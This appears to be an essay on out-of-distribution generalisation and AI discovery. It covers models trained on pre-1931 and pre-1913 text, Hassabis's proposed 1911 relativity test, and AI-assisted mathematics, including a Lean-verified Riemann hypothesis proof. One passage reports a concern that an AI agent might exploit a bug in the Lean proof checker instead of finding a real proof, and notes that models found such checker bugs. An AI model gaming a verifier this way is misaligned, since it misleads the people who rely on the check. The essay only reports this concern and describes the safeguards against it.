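More data from the same source usually makes a model more accurate on that source. For many shifts, accuracy on the shifted data also rises, but only by as much as the existing trend between the two accuracies predicts. Miller and colleagues found this when they trained models on between 1% and 80% of CIFAR-10. For inputs far outside the training data, more data from the same source can make predictions worse. Li and colleagues trained a network on compounds without hydrogen and tested it on compounds with hydrogen. When they increased the number of training compounds from 10,000 to a million, the test error grew fivefold.

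A more varied training set improves performance more on rare cases than on common ones. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) compared training sets of 10 billion and 100 billion different images, with the same total amount of training. With the larger set, the biggest model's ImageNet accuracy rose only from 74.4% to 75.1%, while its score on a test of identifying where in the world household photographs were taken rose from 40.9% to 46.3%. A likely reason is that 10 billion web images already cover ImageNet's objects well but include few pictures of homes in some countries.

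In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested which kinds of variety in the training data matter. They trained CLIP models on datasets of similar size and measured how well they recognised certain objects in sketches.

| Images in training besides photographs | Accuracy on the sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost none | 19.5% |
| Other styles, such as paintings and clip art | 30.1% |
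| Other styles, and sketches of some other possible answers | 28.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of objects that were never possible answers | 36.9% |
| Other styles, and sketches of the tested objects too | 44.3% |

Other styles helped a great deal, but sketches of the wrong objects slightly lowered accuracy. If all the training sketches show cats and chairs, a network can learn that a sketch is probably a cat or a chair, and it will then mislabel a sketch of a dog. Sketches of objects that are not among the possible answers teach the style without linking it to particular answers.

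Examples that break a misleading correlation can change the rule that a network learns. The linear model described earlier relied almost entirely on the larger of two features, 10y and y, where y is the label. If the training data also includes an example in which the larger feature has the wrong sign, the only weights that fit every example are 0 for the larger feature and 1 for the smaller one, so the model learns the correct rule if training continues long enough. The proportion of such examples determines how long that takes. If they make up 1% of the data, the slowest part of the error shrinks about 25 times more slowly than if they make up half.

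*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) proved that, for linear models on easy tasks, a misleading correlation can cause failure through imbalances in the geometry of the data as well as in the proportions of examples, and that removing both imbalances removes the failure. Balancing the proportions alone may therefore not be enough.

A small number of examples can also fill a simple gap in the training data. *Nothing from Something* (2026) tested language models on problems involving zero after training them with few or no such problems. A model already trained on ordinary text reached over 60% accuracy with 64 examples involving zero among 10,000, and over 90% with 1,024. A model without that earlier training needed more of these examples.

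Choosing such examples requires knowing what is missing, and automatic methods cannot yet identify this reliably. Yu and colleagues tested 15 methods for detecting unfamiliar materials from a network's internal representations. The best had an average score of 0.531, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In some settings, a classifier trained on labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar materials could separate them almost perfectly, so the representations contained information that the detectors missed. In other settings, even that classifier failed, so a better detector for the same network would probably not help.

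## Whether trained networks can discover what their data does not contain

More examples can fill a known gap in the training data, but nobody can supply examples of a discovery that no one has made. Whether a network could still make the discovery depends partly on why the data lacks it. An unproved theorem follows from axioms listed in textbooks, so finding the proof takes computation but no new observations. A new physical theory does not follow from existing records. In 1911, physicists could still reconcile Newton's law of gravity with the known motions of the planets by assuming some unseen matter near the sun, so a learner with the records of that time could have proposed general relativity but could not have known that it was right.

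The line between deriving consequences and forming new concepts is not sharp. A computer could in principle find every theorem by listing all strings and checking whether each is a proof. But with 50 symbols there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100, and most interesting proofs are far longer. So mathematicians need good guesses about which steps to try, and they often invent a concept because it makes a proof short enough to find.

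### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can test whether a model can make discoveries by training it only on text from before a known discovery and checking whether it makes that discovery. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions, and predates the digital computer.

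The language model talkie and smaller models of the same kind, all trained on old text, were tested on problems in the programming language Python, with a few example functions in the prompt. A problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts was right. Each model had a modern counterpart with the same architecture, trained on web pages, which include code. The modern models did far better, although the scores of the models trained on old text rose slowly with size.

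Every correct program from the old-text models was either one simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to an example. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, but a model that merely copied the encoder and varied one symbol could also have found the answer within 100 attempts.

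Talkie also scored lower than its twin on knowledge questions, but leaving out those that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two performed similarly on language understanding and numeracy. Poor scans probably explain part of the remaining difference. In a controlled experiment, training on text extracted from scanned pages by conventional software gave 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

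A test of discovery is invalid if the training data includes text from after the model's cutoff. Talkie had learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) filtered their data more strictly for TypewriterLM, a model with 7 billion weights trained on text from 1700 to 1913. They asked several models trained on historical text about historical events. By a lenient standard, the conversational version of talkie correctly described 53.3% of events before its cutoff and 0.9% of later ones. The figures for one version of TypewriterLM were 20.3% and 0.6%.

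Luo and colleagues traced two of the leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to publications that the library catalogue had dated by the year they began. Even at a leak rate below 1%, a single leaked article on relativity could spoil a test of whether a model can discover relativity.

### The 1911 test

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed testing for artificial general intelligence by training a model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report based on an article in *Nature*, describes the proposal.

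The independent researcher Michael Hla tried something similar with a model trained on text from before 1900. He gave it descriptions of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and of Einstein's later thought experiment about a person in a lift. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it usually failed, and Hla reports that it mainly imitated the language of old physics texts.

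This failure is weak evidence about larger models, because a model that cannot answer school-science questions is unlikely to invent relativity, whatever its training data. Luo and colleagues tested the base version of Hla's model on a set of hard school-science questions, most of which offer four answers. It scored 23.9%, about what random guessing would give. Talkie scored 35.6%, and Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 51.6%.

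Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger model of this kind, at the level of GPT-3, in the summer of 2026. They estimate that more than a trillion tokens of historical text are available, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far less capable than those of late 2026, and the supply of text from before 1911 is fixed. Running the test on a model as capable as current ones may therefore require networks that learn from much less data.

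### Whether language models can form new hypotheses

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that current language models could not pass such a test at all. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of reasoning:

- **Deduction** applies a known rule to a case. If all bodies fall at the same rate in a vacuum, a feather and a hammer will land together.
- **Induction** infers a rule from many cases, such as dropping hundreds of objects and finding that they all fall alike.
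- **Abduction** proposes a new cause or rule to explain a surprising result.

He holds that language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but cannot make the kind of abductive jump that led Einstein to general relativity.

Part of the argument is that Newton's theory was so accurate that a network trained to predict observations would have had almost no loss left to reduce. The only known anomaly was in the orbit of Mercury, which turned by about 43 arcseconds per century more than the theory predicted. That is less than a ten-millionth of the angle the planet travels through in that time.

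Zahavy considers the reply that a learner looking for short descriptions would still have had a reason to go beyond Newton's theory. In that theory, it is a coincidence that the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass on which gravity acts, and general relativity explains why they are equal. He answers that general relativity looks simple only in hindsight. A learner that prefers short descriptions might sooner add a hidden planet than adopt a theory of curved space, because the theory makes the description longer before it makes it shorter. This is a serious obstacle for a search that must improve at every step, but less of one for a trained model that can develop several theories in writing before comparing them.

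Zahavy also argues that Einstein found the new idea by imagining a physical experience. A person in free fall feels no gravity, and a person in an accelerating lift feels a force indistinguishable from gravity. Einstein concluded that gravity and the effect of acceleration are the same phenomenon, an idea that became known as the equivalence principle. Zahavy argues that language models cannot do this because they manipulate the language of physics without access to the things it describes. He proposes giving them simulated worlds in which they can act, for example by cutting the lift's cable.

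He concedes that a language model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. It might also detect the conflict between Newton's absolute time and the constant speed of light, or find the mistake that led Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann to reject nearly correct equations in 1913.

This concession is a problem for the 1911 test, because Einstein had already published the equivalence principle in 1907 and a model with a 1911 cutoff could learn it from its training data. The model would still lack other assumptions, such as the link between gravity and curvature, but it would not have to make the jump that Zahavy considers decisive. Hla's model had an earlier cutoff, but Hla supplied the lift in the prompt.

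The claim that models are structurally incapable of abduction is also hard to maintain in general. Zahavy describes the ARC-AGI puzzles as a test of abductive reasoning because they give too few examples for a statistical approach. The best systems now solve most of these puzzles. In November 2026, the historian Mark Humphries reported in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* that the model formed hypotheses and researched an open historical problem from start to finish. However, hypotheses about past events can use familiar concepts, whereas general relativity needed a new concept of gravity.

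Zahavy limits the proposal about simulated worlds to the physical sciences, but says that mathematics also needs abductive jumps, in an abstract landscape instead of a physical one. Mathematical discoveries are therefore relevant evidence, and models made many in 2026.

### Mathematical results that were in no training data

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős expected the number to grow hardly faster than n, but some arrangements have many more such pairs. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the orbit study, called the result a real conceptual advance. 张 reports him saying that the model had not relied on brute force and had introduced some new abstractions on a small scale. But it had also combined ideas already in the literature, and he did not consider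 the result a leap like Einstein's.

In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The conjecture concerns maps given by polynomials, such as

(x, y) → (x, y + x²)

The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks small areas, and here it is 1 everywhere. The map also has a polynomial inverse, (u, v) → (u, v − u²). The conjecture said that a polynomial map always has such an inverse if its determinant is a nonzero constant. To check a counterexample, one only has to calculate the determinant and find two inputs that the map sends to the same output. Finding a counterexample is harder because there are infinitely many polynomials, so one needs a good idea of where to look.

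A result from August shows how little guidance a model can need. Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line. Claude didn't prove it, but raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. TechSpot reported that the people involved mostly encouraged the model, for example by telling it to keep going. Two Anthropic mathematicians examined the work, and the company also produced a version that the proof assistant Lean could check. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide".

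### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. Anthropic had not expected the methods from August to lead to one. Alpöge guided the model repeatedly over months of work, whereas OpenAI had found most of the 377 results it released in October with a single prompt each. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, draws this contrast from reporting by Quanta Magazine.

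Alpöge chose the general strategy of combining two ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting. The proof is based on an older argument for a version of the hypothesis that concerns polynomials instead of whole numbers. The older argument depends on repeated zeros, which have no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. The new proof replaces them with a long chain of operations called theta lifts, which number theorists already knew. Claude worked out how long the chain should be, and Alpöge credits it with dozens of other surprising steps.

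The parts of the proof were known, and it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, but using theta lifts as a substitute for repeated zeros was new. The proof therefore does not fit neatly on either side of the original distinction. Mathematicians cannot yet say how many other new concepts it contains. It is 17 million lines of Lean code, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

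They can nevertheless be sure that it is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same proof file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
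4. Several independent programs checked every step of the proof.

Two of the programs come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. Joachim Breitner, who wrote one of them, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that some people feared an AI agent might exploit a bug in Lean instead of finding a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do so unprompted, but models had found several bugs in proof checkers during 2026.

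The result also shows how much reasoning differs from learning by example. The networks in Pozdnyakov's theorem almost never learn to predict the Möbius function from examples, but a model trained largely on text helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is equivalent to a statement about that function.

Lists of successes can mislead, because companies might publish only the problems that happened to suit their models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), replies that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign more often than any other problem. This largely removes the objection for mathematics, but not for fields where results can't be checked as exactly.

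It can also be hard to tell where a model got its ideas. When OpenAI announced in September that a model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that the company had taken up the problem after learning of a method he and Alpöge were using. OpenAI denied this, as Scientific American reports. The proof is certified in Lean, but the certification doesn't show who first had the idea.

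### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

A finished proof also does not show which stage of training enabled the model to find it. Reinforcement learning after pretraining may have given the model new abilities or only made it use existing ones more reliably.

Researchers try to tell these apart by allowing many attempts per problem. Suppose a model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 1%, and reinforcement learning then raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero.

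| Model | Average success with one attempt | Average success within 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5.5% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% |

In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues reported that models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than the original models when each had one attempt per problem. When each had many attempts, the original models solved more. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly made the models favour solutions they could already produce.

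Lifan Yuan and colleagues found evidence to the contrary in the same year. They taught a model individual operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it on combinations of those operations. The model then solved longer combinations than any in its training. It could also combine operations in a different task for which it had learned only the individual operations. Ordinary training on the same data did not have these effects.

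The findings are compatible, because improving each step can make a much larger difference to a long solution. If a model gets each of eight steps right 20% of the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 400,000 attempts. If training raises the rate per step to 90%, it solves the problem 43% of the time. The original model would almost certainly have failed even with hundreds of attempts, although it could already do every step some of the time. Whether this counts as a new ability depends on whether one judges the individual steps or the whole solution.

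### The coverage theorem

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, made precise how much a pretrained model must already be able to do. They analysed best-of-N sampling, a simple alternative to reinforcement learning in which the model writes N answers and a scoring rule picks the best. Let π(y|x) be the probability that some successful reference source gives answer y to problem x, and let p(y|x) be the model's probability for the same answer. Their measure of poor coverage is

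Cov_N = probability that π(y|x)/p(y|x) ≥ N

for problems and answers drawn from the reference source. It is the share of good answers that the model makes at least N times too unlikely. (Coverage here concerns the model's own answers, not its training data.)

They proved that, with about N samples, the model falls short of the reference source by roughly Cov_N. For example, suppose each problem has one correct answer, which the reference source always gives. The model gives that answer with probability 1/50 on 80% of problems and one in a billion on the rest. With N = 1,000, Cov_N is 20%. In 1,000 attempts, the model will almost certainly solve any one of the easier problems, but it has only about a one-in-a-million chance of solving any one of the others.

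Chen and colleagues also proved that next-word training improves coverage, and can do so faster than it reduces the loss. But in one experiment, coverage got worse late in training while the model's fit to the data kept improving, so the model with the lowest loss is not always the best starting point. The theory assumes that good answers have some minimum probability in the training data. They say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary for reinforcement learning.

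No text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and no model would write 17 million correct lines in a single attempt. A search doesn't have to get everything right at once if it can check parts of a solution separately. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 intermediate results, and the model proves each in one attempt out of 100. Writing the whole proof at once would take about 10²⁰⁰⁰ attempts, but with a check after each result, about 100,000 are enough. The gradual curriculum that Bu and colleagues analysed works for the same reason. Lean can confirm that an intermediate result is true, but not that it will be useful, so the model or a person still has to choose useful ones.

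Physics in 1911 had no such checker. A model could have tested a new theory of gravity for consistency and compared it with Mercury's orbit, but astronomers did not measure how the sun bends starlight until 1919. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything one can definitely test. In the natural sciences, whether they work depends on how quickly someone can run the experiments. 张 reports that some research groups are building systems in which a model plans experiments, robots carry them out, and the model uses the results to form new hypotheses.
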